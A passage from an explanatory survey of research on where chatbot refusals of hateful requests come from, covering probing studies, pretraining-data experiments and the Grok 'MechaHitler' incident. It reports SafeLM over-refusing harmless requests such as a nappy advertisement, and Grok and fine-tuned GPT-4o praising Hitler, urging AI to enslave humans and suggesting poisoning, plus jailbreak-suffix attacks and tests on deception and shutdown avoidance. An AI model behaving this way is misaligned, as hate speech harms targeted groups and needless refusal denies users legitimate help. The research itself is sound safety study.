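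Harmfulness remained as readable as before at the end of the request in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time.

Just before the reply, the network's representations of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones. The more a version's rate of complying with harmful requests had risen, the smaller the remaining separation tended to be. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, a request for instructions on robbing a bank scored 1.02 just before the reply in the original Llama 3.1 8B. After training on general instructions, the model began to write a plan, and the score fell to 0.52. After training on maths problems instead, it still refused, and the score was 1.01.

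When Cao and colleagues gave the original models harmless requests written to look harmful, the probe just before the reply flagged 47% to 83% of them, while the probe at the end of the request flagged 1% to 6%. The later probe seems to measure something like an inclination to refuse, and the earlier one something closer to what the request actually asks for.

The scores were near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless test requests came from different collections. When harmful requests came from unfamiliar sources, the probe at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of them, even in the original models. On requests from new sources, the versions that refused less still kept more of the original separation at the end of the request (median 84%) than just before the reply (median 46%).

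Cao and colleagues also stress that a probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use. Another of their probes could detect fairly well whether a request was longer than usual, though length has no obvious bearing on whether to refuse a request.

The distinction suggests that pretraining supplies most of the recognition and post-training strengthens the connection from recognition to refusal. The results from the four base models that Arditi and colleagues examined are consistent with this, as is the finding by An and colleagues that Gemma 2 9B needed hardly any help to recognise harmful requests once it had seen example refusals. However, a simpler reading of the base-model evidence is that a pattern separating requests about bombs from requests about pasta may only track their subject, and a model can represent the subject of Nazism without representing that praising it is wrong.

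### Toxic features that survive training

Post-training could reduce hateful output by erasing what the model learned from hateful text, or by making the model less likely to use it. Lee, Bai and colleagues investigated these two possibilities in the medium-sized GPT-2 in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Their experiment concerned toxic text and did not involve requests or refusals.

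Each layer of GPT-2 contains 4,096 units that, when active, make certain words more likely. The researchers trained a probe on about half a million online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, then looked for units whose effect resembled the pattern the probe had learned to associate with toxicity. Most of the clearest examples promoted swearing, insults or sexual terms, and few were specific to racism. Suppressing a single unit's effect lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 text openings chosen to provoke abuse.

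They then trained the model to prefer ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences to toxic ones, which lowered the score to 0.208. The toxic units had hardly changed, but they were less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the activations away from the values that trigger them. A small, targeted change to the network brought the score back to 0.458, slightly above where it had started.

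Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small and widely spread because training penalized moving away from the original model. This fits the training formula, in which the reward makes an abusive reply less likely but never impossible. A chat model that declines to write the Hitler speech may likewise keep everything it needs to write one. But modern post-training is much longer and more varied than the training in this experiment, and could change more of what a model learned in pretraining.

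### Tracing refusals to training examples

None of these measurements identifies the text a representation came from. If a direction works in a base model, the model acquired it in pretraining, but the source could be novels and forum threads or the transcripts of earlier chatbots. If a direction works only in the chat version, post-training changed the computation, but either a rule against hatred or training for obedience could have moved the direction.

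Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to connect refusal to individual post-training examples. They began with Llama 3.2 3B, a finished chat model, and used a sparse autoencoder to pick out 75 features that differed between harmful and harmless requests. A simple formula then predicted how likely the model was to begin its reply with "I can't":

predicted score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₇₅f₇₅

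Here each *f* is the strength of a feature and each *w* is its weight. A positive weight means that the feature predicts refusal.

Several features concerned hatred. One was active for requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups, and another for requests to stereotype protected groups as inferior. Both had negative weights, so their activity predicted that the model would comply. The model refused 32% of the 50 prompts that activated the first feature most, compared with 42.9% overall. This suggests that the model can also detect hateful themes without refusing, although the first feature responds to other things as well.

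Habibi and colleagues next estimated how one training step on each of 200 examples would change the weights. Half were refusals of harmful requests and half were answers to harmless ones. The example that would most strengthen the link between the ethnic and religious feature and refusal was a refusal to explain why someone might not speak English.

Another example was a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. Training on it strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, but also the links from refusal to ethnic and religious characterisation and to demeaning requests about protected groups. A model could therefore come to refuse more racist requests after training on an example that has nothing to do with race.

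Marks and colleagues would expect something like this, since a speaker who declines to write about cruelty probably declines to write racist abuse too. But some of the effect must be a general increase in refusing, because the same example also pushed ordinary trivia questions towards refusal, by more than it pushed any of the hateful themes.

The formula also predicts the model's behavior only roughly. Its predictions of whether the model would refuse were right in 64% to 70% of cases, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 50% to 68%. As a practical check, the researchers trained the model on all 200 examples and again without the ones they judged to have the wrong effects. The model trained on fewer examples handled 84% of a small test set correctly, compared with 79.5% for the one trained on all 200. The researchers did not test removing the same number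 of examples at random, so the improvement may not be due to their selection.

The features for ethnic stereotypes were already in the model before the first of the 200 examples, and researchers cannot use this method to determine which earlier text produced them. They have to change the pretraining text and train a model again to find out.

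## What happens when the pretraining data are changed

The most direct test of the text account is to pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text that differs in a known way, give both the same post-training, and compare their replies. Adding examples of people declining should make refusals more common if the text account is right, and change almost nothing if the strict rules account is right. Pretraining is expensive, so most of these experiments use models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. The experiments' main results cover toxic text, harmful requests in general or other bad behaviour, with no separate refusal rate for hateful requests.

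### Filtering out toxic text

The simplest change is to delete abusive pages. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the text. For the toxicity experiments, they rated the documents in C4 with Perspective, deleted those that scored above a chosen threshold, and pretrained a new model on the rest.

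To measure toxic output, the researchers had each model continue half-finished sentences from RealToxicityPrompts and openings designed to bring out bias about gender, race and religion. To measure how well each model recognised toxic text, they trained it to label posts as hateful or offensive and tested it on new posts. Every model received the same training in labelling, so consistent differences in recognition must have come from pretraining. The table shows average changes relative to a model pretrained on all of C4.

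| Filter | Documents kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest toxicity filter | 61% | −52% | −5.2% |
| Moderate toxicity filter | 86% | −24% | −1.6% |
| Inverse filter, which deletes the least toxic pages | 92% | +16% | +1.4% |
| Strictest quality filter, which keeps pages resembling books and Wikipedia | 46% | +10% | +1.8% |

Filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data greatly reduced the model's toxic output and slightly reduced its ability to recognize toxic text. Most of the loss in recognition was on DynaHate, a collection of posts that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers. With the strictest filter, the score on the later of DynaHate's two test rounds fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. A shortage of text doesn't explain the loss, because the quality filter removed more documents and recognition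 improved.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a similar test on very small models. Deleting the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful significantly reduced the models' measured bias, more than deleting the same number of harmless sentences did. Having a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias only slightly, perhaps because the larger model added its own biases. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), rewriting substantially reduced toxic output, though it could also weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity.

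These results support the text account's general idea that a model's output follows its training text. But a model can write less abuse without ever refusing to write it. Losing the ability to recognize toxic text could even make refusal harder to teach, since a model has to detect that a request is hateful before it can refuse it for that reason. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers prioritize recognition during pretraining and reduce toxic output by other means afterwards.

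### Adding posts from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the opposite change in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretraining versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They pretrained each version twice with different random seeds.

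They then had the models continue 3,000 openings from ToxiGen, whose toxic passages target 13 groups, including ethnic minorities and disabled people. Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text.

| Stage | No 4chan data | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) | 39.3 | 37.6 |
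| After preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| With weak steering away from toxicity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| With strong steering away from toxicity | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan posts made the base model more toxic, as the text account predicts, but they also made the toxicity much easier to remove. After preference training, the model with 4chan data scored 11 points lower on toxicity than the clean one. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models were less than two points apart. Results on RealToxicityPrompts were similar. The model with 4chan data scored 13.0 and the clean one 29.7 after preference training, compared with 25.8 and 28.0 after supervised fine-tuning.

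The explanation that Li and colleagues propose starts from the fact that a network represents more features than it has numbers per token, so the directions for different features must overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with directions for common, harmless features, training against toxicity also disturbs those features. They define the entanglement of a feature *i* as

entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| among all other features j

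where each *v* is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The product is then the cosine similarity of the two directions, and the bars remove any minus sign. In a toy network with 12 features and only four numbers per token, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. The difference shrank as the researchers added more examples of them.

If real models behave like this, a model trained on very little abuse lacks a distinct representation of it. Probes on Olmo-1B gave some support for this. On average, they identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on clean data. The difference is small, but the 4chan model also had more components where the probes were unusually accurate, which matters because the steering method changes only the 30 components where the probes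 are most accurate.

The result with supervised fine-tuning was weaker, possibly because the example answers contain no abusive replies to train against. Preference training includes rejected replies, so a model that represents toxicity distinctly may learn more from the contrast between preferred and rejected replies.

The formula for prior and reward does not predict this reversal, because with the same reward, a more toxic prior should produce a more toxic chat model. The 4chan posts must therefore have changed how well post-training worked, as well as the probabilities it started from.

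Raising the share of 4chan data to 20% gave a score of 29.3 after preference training, slightly worse than with 10%. The models with 4chan data were also trained on more text in total, and 4chan differs from C4 in style as well as in toxicity, so other differences may have contributed to the gain. The main tests measured toxic continuations, not refusals. In a smaller test, the researchers attacked the models with 200 harmful requests followed by strings of odd characters. Without steering, the 4chan data did not make the model more likely to refuse. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on the model with 10% 4chan data and 80% on the clean one. With strong steering, the figures were 38.5% and 46%.

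### Rewriting harmful pages and adding refusals

The *Safety Pretraining* experiments by Maini and colleagues come closer to testing where refusals originate, because they put refusals into the pretraining text. Automatic classifiers rated each web page from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The researchers then pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the text.

The researchers had an AI model rewrite pages rated 1 to 3 so that the pages explained the harm. One original page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what lynchings were and how they were connected to racism.

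The researchers turned pages rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful, such as harassment, discrimination or fraud, and an assistant politely declines and explains why. They replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher", so the training text included refusals by many kinds of speaker. Finally, they turned the dialogues into articles that explain why such behaviour is wrong.

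All the models received instruction training that included example refusals. The researchers then trained them on school maths problems, since even harmless training of this kind can weaken refusals. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful compliance rate after maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
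| Pages rated 0 and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral explanations | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest pages slightly increased harmful compliance, though the five-point difference could partly be chance. Each addition then reduced it, the rewritten pages by 10.2 points, the refusal dialogues by 8.5, and the moral explanations by 5.1. Maini and colleagues credit the moral explanations with the largest gain, but by their own figures it was the smallest.

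The dialogues had the effect that the text account predicts for a corpus with more examples of people declining. The base models also differed before any post-training. Given harmful requests reworded as half-finished text, the ordinary model produced harmful continuations 44% of the time, and the safety-pretrained one 11%.

Straight after the instruction training, however, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests. The rules account predicts this similarity, but it is not strong evidence that the pretraining text had stopped mattering, because differences are hard to detect when rates are near zero. The maths training then nearly quadrupled harmful compliance in the ordinary model and raised it only a little in the safety-pretrained one. In these experiments, example refusals were enough to make a model decline direct requests, and the pretraining text affected how well that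 behaviour survived later training.

AI models wrote the added dialogues, following the researchers' guidelines. The assistant in the dialogues was to acknowledge the request without judging the user, decline clearly and give a reason. These guidelines are much like a developer's rule on refusals, but applied during pretraining instead of afterwards. The result shows that a model can learn to refuse from pretraining text, but not that refusals are common enough in human writing to teach it.

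### Warning tags and the cost in helpfulness

Maini and colleagues reached their lowest rate by also marking harmful text. During pretraining, they inserted copies of a warning token at random points in unsafe passages, equal to 5% of each passage's length. When the finished model writes a reply, the software keeps several possible continuations and calculates how likely the warning token is to come next in each. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and chooses among the rest by ordinary likelihood. A continuation that began a racist speech could be discarded this way.

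When the researchers used the tags throughout pretraining, harmful compliance after the maths training was about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the tags only in post-training. The earlier exposure therefore seems to have given the model a more durable link between the tag and harmful text. The 8% figure also depends partly on the selection rule, which developers apply from outside the model.

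In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the released version of this model, SafeLM, and reported that it refuses too many harmless requests. It would not write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate, and it declined to write an advertisement for nappies because they were a children's product. An AI judge rated it helpful on 88.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for a model with standard pretraining. It scored 13% on a strict test of following precise instructions, while the standard model scored 27%.

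Maini and colleagues had found no increase in refusals when they tested their models on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Both findings can be right, because Maini and colleagues compared models with nearly identical post-training, whereas SafeLM and the standard model in the later test also differed in post-training. The pretraining text may therefore not have caused the extra refusals. SafeLM's answers also beat those of an older reference model more often than the standard model's did (38% against 23%), although the standard model was trained on six times as much text. Still, SafeLM refused a request for a nappy advertisement, which a human writer would have accepted.

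The timing of such changes also matters. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared models whose safety measures began at the start of pretraining, after 20% or after 60%, using the same data sources. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% to 60% often gave the most robust models, especially after later training on harmless data. Starting at the beginning worked better when the software also steered generation towards safe text, and it produced a clearer internal separation between harmful and harmless examples.

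### Safety reflection during pretraining

Li, Tang and colleagues also argue that a model pretrained on a perfectly clean corpus could still give harmful answers by combining harmless facts. To test this, they pretrained models with 135 million parameters on descriptions of a small, invented set of drugs and their effects. They counted a statement that a certain drug causes heart failure as harmless, since a patient might need to know it, but counted an answer to someone who wanted to cause heart failure as harmful.

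The researchers deleted every text that started with a dangerous effect and then named a drug that causes it. The model could still work out the answers from the warnings that remained. When the researchers wrote the start of its reply, it gave the harmful answer 30.6% of the time, and after further harmless training, 43.2%. Rewriting the harmful texts as warnings led to higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Deleting every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but the model's score on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

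A model trained without Nazi speeches could probably still write one if its training text included history books and other political speeches. A developer who tried to prevent this only by deleting text would have to remove much of what a history student needs.

Li, Tang and colleagues propose safety reflection pretraining, which teaches a model to judge text as it goes along. They split ordinary web pages into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small safety classifier label each one. They inserted the label, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the kind of harm, straight after the segment. After an unsafe segment, they also added the token that marks the end of a document. A model that predicts this text well learns to assess what it has just written and to stop if it is unsafe. The researchers added the same labels to the example answers in post-training.

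Researchers tested models with 1.7 billion parameters by writing the start of a harmful reply for them, similar to "Sure, here's", and measuring how often the models went on to comply.

| Where the safety labels appeared | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| In pretraining only | 65.5% |
| In post-training only | 17.7% |
| In both | 7.5% |

Adding labels only in pretraining reduced harmful continuations in the base model from 9.9% to 2.9% but made no difference to the finished chat model. The researchers attribute this to the difference between the two training stages. Ordinary example answers in post-training contain no labels, so a model trained on them stops producing labels. The labels in pretraining could help the chat model only if post-training kept it producing them.

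That result counts against the strict text account, at least for this kind of habit. The difference between 17.7% and 7.5% also counts against the strict rules account, because post-training was the same in both cases. As with the refusal dialogues, the labels came from a standard the researchers chose, not from human writing.

The protection was weaker when someone other than the provider controlled the model. In their main test of further training, the researchers assumed that the provider could mix in a few examples with safety labels and prompt the model to start with a reflection. Without these measures, harmful compliance was 20.8% after training on maths problems, compared with 0% with them. After training on harmful examples, it was 79.5% without the measures and 7.0% with them.

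### Stories about well-behaved AI

A developer could also change how the training text portrays AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. They had AI models write millions of news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and other documents about AI systems facing difficult choices. One model's pretraining text included documents in which the AI behaved well, and another's included documents in which it behaved badly. These documents made up about 1% of each model's pretraining text.

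The test had 4,174 questions about deception, seeking power, avoiding shutdown and similar subjects. Each described a situation to an "AI assistant" and offered two actions, one acceptable and one misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers intended. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect extended to situations unlike those in the documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

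| Pretraining text | Situations the stories covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would pick the acceptable action 50% of the time, so the ordinary base model had only a weak preference for it. Training on stories of AI behaving well made that preference strong, even in situations the stories didn't cover.

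The effect persisted after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same example answers and preference training, including many safety examples. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, which resembles the result with 4chan posts.

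Adding the stories only in the last 1% or so of base training had a similar effect to including them throughout. The rate after post-training was 15.2% when they were added late and 13.2% when they appeared throughout. The models with added stories scored an average of two to four percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

Tice and colleagues' result supports the text account's claim that a model learns what an assistant is like from descriptions of assistants, and that what it learns can survive post-training. But they did not test hateful requests, so their result doesn't show that the same model would decline to praise Hitler. In many of the situations they did test, behaving well means respecting the intentions of the people in charge, and a model could learn to do that and still write a racist joke for a user who wanted one.

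### Why deleting hatred and adding objections differ

The sum over possible speakers helps explain why deleting text and adding text have different effects. In the earlier invented example, the model's total probability of refusing in a chat was 30% if assistants in the training text refused 40% of requests for a speech praising Hitler. If a developer deletes everything that extremists wrote, the assistant's weight rises from 0.70 to 0.78, but the total rises only to 33%. If the developer instead adds enough refusals to raise the assistant's own rate to 90%, the total rises to 65%.

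Deleting racist text from the pretraining data has little effect on a chatbot's replies because a reply in an extremist's voice was already unlikely. It has much more effect on how a model continues a racist forum post, where an extremist's voice is the most likely continuation. This fits the large fall in toxic output that Longpre and colleagues measured. It also fits the finding in *Safety Pretraining* that training on only the safest pages did not reduce harmful compliance.

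The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 31% without any added text, but it is only an apparent exception because it removed text about how AI systems behave. Removing that text changed the model's predictions about how the assistant itself would behave, which deleting Nazi forums would not do.

Deleting pretraining data can also remove text that helps a model refuse, such as replies that condemn a racist post or histories of the Holocaust. Text that describes and rejects hatred gives the model both information about it and an example of how someone responds to it. Tice and colleagues make a similar point about their own stories, in which the AI often considers the bad action before deciding against it.

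The 4chan posts seem to have helped the model get better at recognizing abusive text. They cannot have helped by giving it examples of declining, because a forum full of abuse has few good ones.

### From small models to large ones

Some evidence suggests these effects would also appear in larger models. Safety reflection gave the best protection at every size Li, Tang and colleagues tried, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the amount of data, though they add that nobody knows exactly how safety measures in pretraining scale.

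Other evidence suggests that the benefits of including safety labels in pretraining could shrink as models get larger. Among models trained on the labels only in post-training, larger ones were much better at spotting unsafe text, which narrowed the gap with models trained on the labels throughout. A larger model may depend less on its pretraining text to learn a standard that its developer introduces later.

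The 4chan effect might shrink for another reason. If a network represents N features with M numbers per token, and N is larger than M, the average entanglement cannot be lower than

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

For the toy network, with N = 12 and M = 4, this limit is 0.43. Doubling M to 8 would halve it to 0.21. Large networks have many more numbers per token, so toxicity may overlap less with other features, although they probably represent more features too. Their developers also use far more text, which may contain enough hateful material for a model to represent toxicity distinctly without added 4chan data. Li, Chen and colleagues advise developers to find the best proportion of 4chan data by experiment and do not recommend 25%.

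Tice and colleagues also used less post-training than is now common at the leading companies, with no reinforcement learning and no training to reason before answering. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* cites work that OpenAI and Anthropic each published in 2026 on adding documents about good behaviour late in training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether such effects last. In one study, documents about a model's constitution improved its behaviour, and the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. In another, the effects tended to disappear when the model learned to reason, and more realistic conversations and tasks showed no clear improvement.

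## When a small change makes a chatbot praise Hitler

A finished chatbot can start praising Hitler after a much smaller change than training a new model on different pretraining text. Grok did so in July 2025 after its developer altered its instructions. In an experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o did the same after further training on 6,000 examples of faulty code. If the pretraining text stayed the same, it can't have caused the new behavior by itself, but it may explain why such small changes led to praise for Hitler.

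### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies publicly when users tag it in posts on Musk's social network X. On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. xAI edited Grok's published system prompt over that holiday weekend, according to *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). In the new text, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) adds that such claims had to be substantiated, but dates the edit to Monday 7 July.

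A second change followed that night. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored a set of old instructions. The update stayed live for 16 hours.

The best-known posts date from 8 July. An X account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in floods in Texas "future fascists". Grok gave that name to a woman in a screenshot and commented on the surname with "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what seems to be the video in the screenshot to a 2021 TikTok post, and found no sign that the X account was the woman's. When users asked Grok what it meant, it replied with stereotypes about Jews. One user asked which 20th-century figure would be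 best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. When asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps, as Czopek recounts.

Grok also called itself "MechaHitler". *When AI goes full Nazi*, by OHPI, an Australian charity that studies online hate, describes some of the posts as obvious parodies, including the ones that led Grok to use that name. Grok's reply to a request for parody is a different kind of evidence from its reply to a user who asks what a surname has to do with anything, and the screenshots include both.

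xAI deleted several of the posts the same day, as CBS News reported, and paused Grok's replies that evening. It later removed the old code, reorganised the system around it and published a new system prompt. It also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, which it had planned to do anyway.

### What xAI blamed

xAI said it had tested the instructions piece by piece and found three lines responsible. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduces the statement. One line described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already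 shown in a thread, including hate speech. Grok followed the earlier posts when it should have refused.

None of the three lines mentions Jews, Hitler or race. In terms of the sum over speakers, they moved weight from an assistant to the sort of person already posting in the thread, who would not refuse. This fits the text account easily. It can also fit the rules account, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread is itself a rule, and it conflicted with whatever rule against hatred Grok had. As with other system prompts, we can't use this case to choose between the two accounts.

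Outsiders also can't check xAI's diagnosis. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. That history does include the "politically incorrect" line, which was also live on 8 July, so it may have contributed. xAI also has not said exactly what it improved before 4 July. If it trained the model further, the instructions were not the only change.

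Musk gave two other explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Maginative reports that three days later he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was too much "garbage" in the foundation model (the underlying model, before any instructions). This is compatible with xAI's statement, because the instructions could have determined which kind of speaker Grok imitated, while the training text determined what that speaker would say. But Musk gave no measurements, and "garbage" is vague.

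Other claims about Grok's training text are guesses. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that those posts caused the antisemitism. OHPI suggested that data from far-right conspiracy sites caused an earlier episode in May 2025, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in reply to questions about baseball and tax. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt, which fits better with how suddenly the episode began and with Grok raising the subject in reply to unrelated questions.

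Instructions have limits, however. The New York Times put the same questions to Grok under successive prompts. According to The Decoder's summary, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, but Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination.

The name "MechaHitler" also came back after the faulty instructions were removed. According to an xAI statement that Willison quotes, Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found the meme about its predecessor and answered with it. A few lines of web text were enough to produce the name, though xAI had not trained Grok 4 to use it or told it to. xAI then changed the prompt again.

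### Training on insecure code

Experiments can separate these influences better, because researchers know exactly what they changed. The best-known one came from Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they collected 6,000 examples of a user asking an assistant for code, such as a function that copies a file. In each example, the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention the flaw. They trained GPT-4o and several other chat models on these examples, then asked the models ordinary open-ended questions.

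The trained GPT-4o often gave malicious answers. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband put antifreeze in muffins. It also praised Nazis. Nolan (2025), in *Researchers trained AI models to write flawed code*, reports that the models called Hitler a "misunderstood genius". Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. These rates cover malicious answers of every kind, with no separate figure for praise of Nazis. The questions were harmless and the model volunteered the praise, so these aren't refusal rates.

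Two comparisons help to explain the effect. In the first, the researchers kept the faulty code but changed the request so that the user wanted it for a computer security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared after training on this version. GPT-4o had therefore learned more from the original examples than the code itself. In the second, the researchers trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. This model gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the model trained on faulty code. But the code-trained model refused when they asked it for a napalm recipe.

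Training on numbers also worked. The researchers used sequences with unpleasant associations, including 666, 911 and the neo-Nazi code 1488, and the resulting model recommended scamming and stealing to a user who wanted quick money. The numbers contain no advice or opinions, and are connected to crime and Nazism only because they appear alongside those subjects in human writing.

### The toxic persona inside GPT-4o

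In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated what such training changes inside the network. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any of the fields made the model broadly malicious, but training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

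They then trained a sparse autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's pretraining text to pick out features in its activity. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models and tested each by steering. Ten had strong effects, and the strongest of these was active in pretraining documents where morally questionable characters speak, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

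The feature was also an early sign of trouble, becoming more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the model's answers still looked normal. Malicious answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code in the training data was bad.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated much of this on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave malicious answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice. Features for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and being an assistant became less active. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature produced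 malicious answers 62% of the time, well above the rate after harmful training. Strengthening features picked at random from the same list had almost no effect.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Training the models on those documents did not reliably make them malicious, but training them on the same material did after an AI model had turned it into questions and answers. This may be because the answers are presented as the assistant's own words, while the villain in a story is another character. The wording may matter as well, since an AI wrote the question-and-answer pairs and people wrote the stories. The experiment doesn't fully separate these two explanations.

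### Choosing a speaker

These results are the main support for Marks and colleagues' "persona selection model". In their view, post-training selects and refines one of the speakers that the model learned to imitate in pretraining, the assistant. They credit earlier versions of the idea to several writers, including Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that a chatbot's conversation is best understood as role play. Early users of ChatGPT saw something similar. Vock (2022), in *ChatGPT proves that AI still has a racism problem*, and Gaumond and Wittes (2023), in *It Was Smart for an AI*, both found that it turned down direct requests for racist material but often complied when asked to write as a racist.

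On this view, a training example works as evidence about who is speaking. Let *z* be a possible speaker, and let each example consist of a request *x* and an answer *y*. Bayes' rule gives

p(z | examples) ∝ p(z) × p(y₁ | x₁, z) × p(y₂ | x₂, z) × …

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the speaker is either a conscientious assistant or a saboteur, and that the odds of a saboteur start at 1 to 999. If a saboteur is twice as likely as the assistant to give each faulty answer, ten examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the probability of a saboteur rises from 0.1% to 51%. If the user asked for faulty code, both speakers would supply it. Each factor is then close to 1, and the odds hardly move. That is the result with the security course.

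The evidence in each example can also be weak. With a factor of only 1.001 per example, 6,000 examples would still raise the probability of a saboteur to 29%. Fine-tuning doesn't actually perform this calculation, and the persona explanation predicts the direction of a change much better than its size. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that the models were not coherent, because the same model gave a pleasant answer one time and a malicious one the next.

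Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. The model then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late 1870s and 1880s. People who used those names tended to live then, so the training had apparently made the model answer like someone from the 19th century. The loss of a refusal can't explain this change, because neither the bird names nor the number of states is harmful information that a chatbot would refuse to give.

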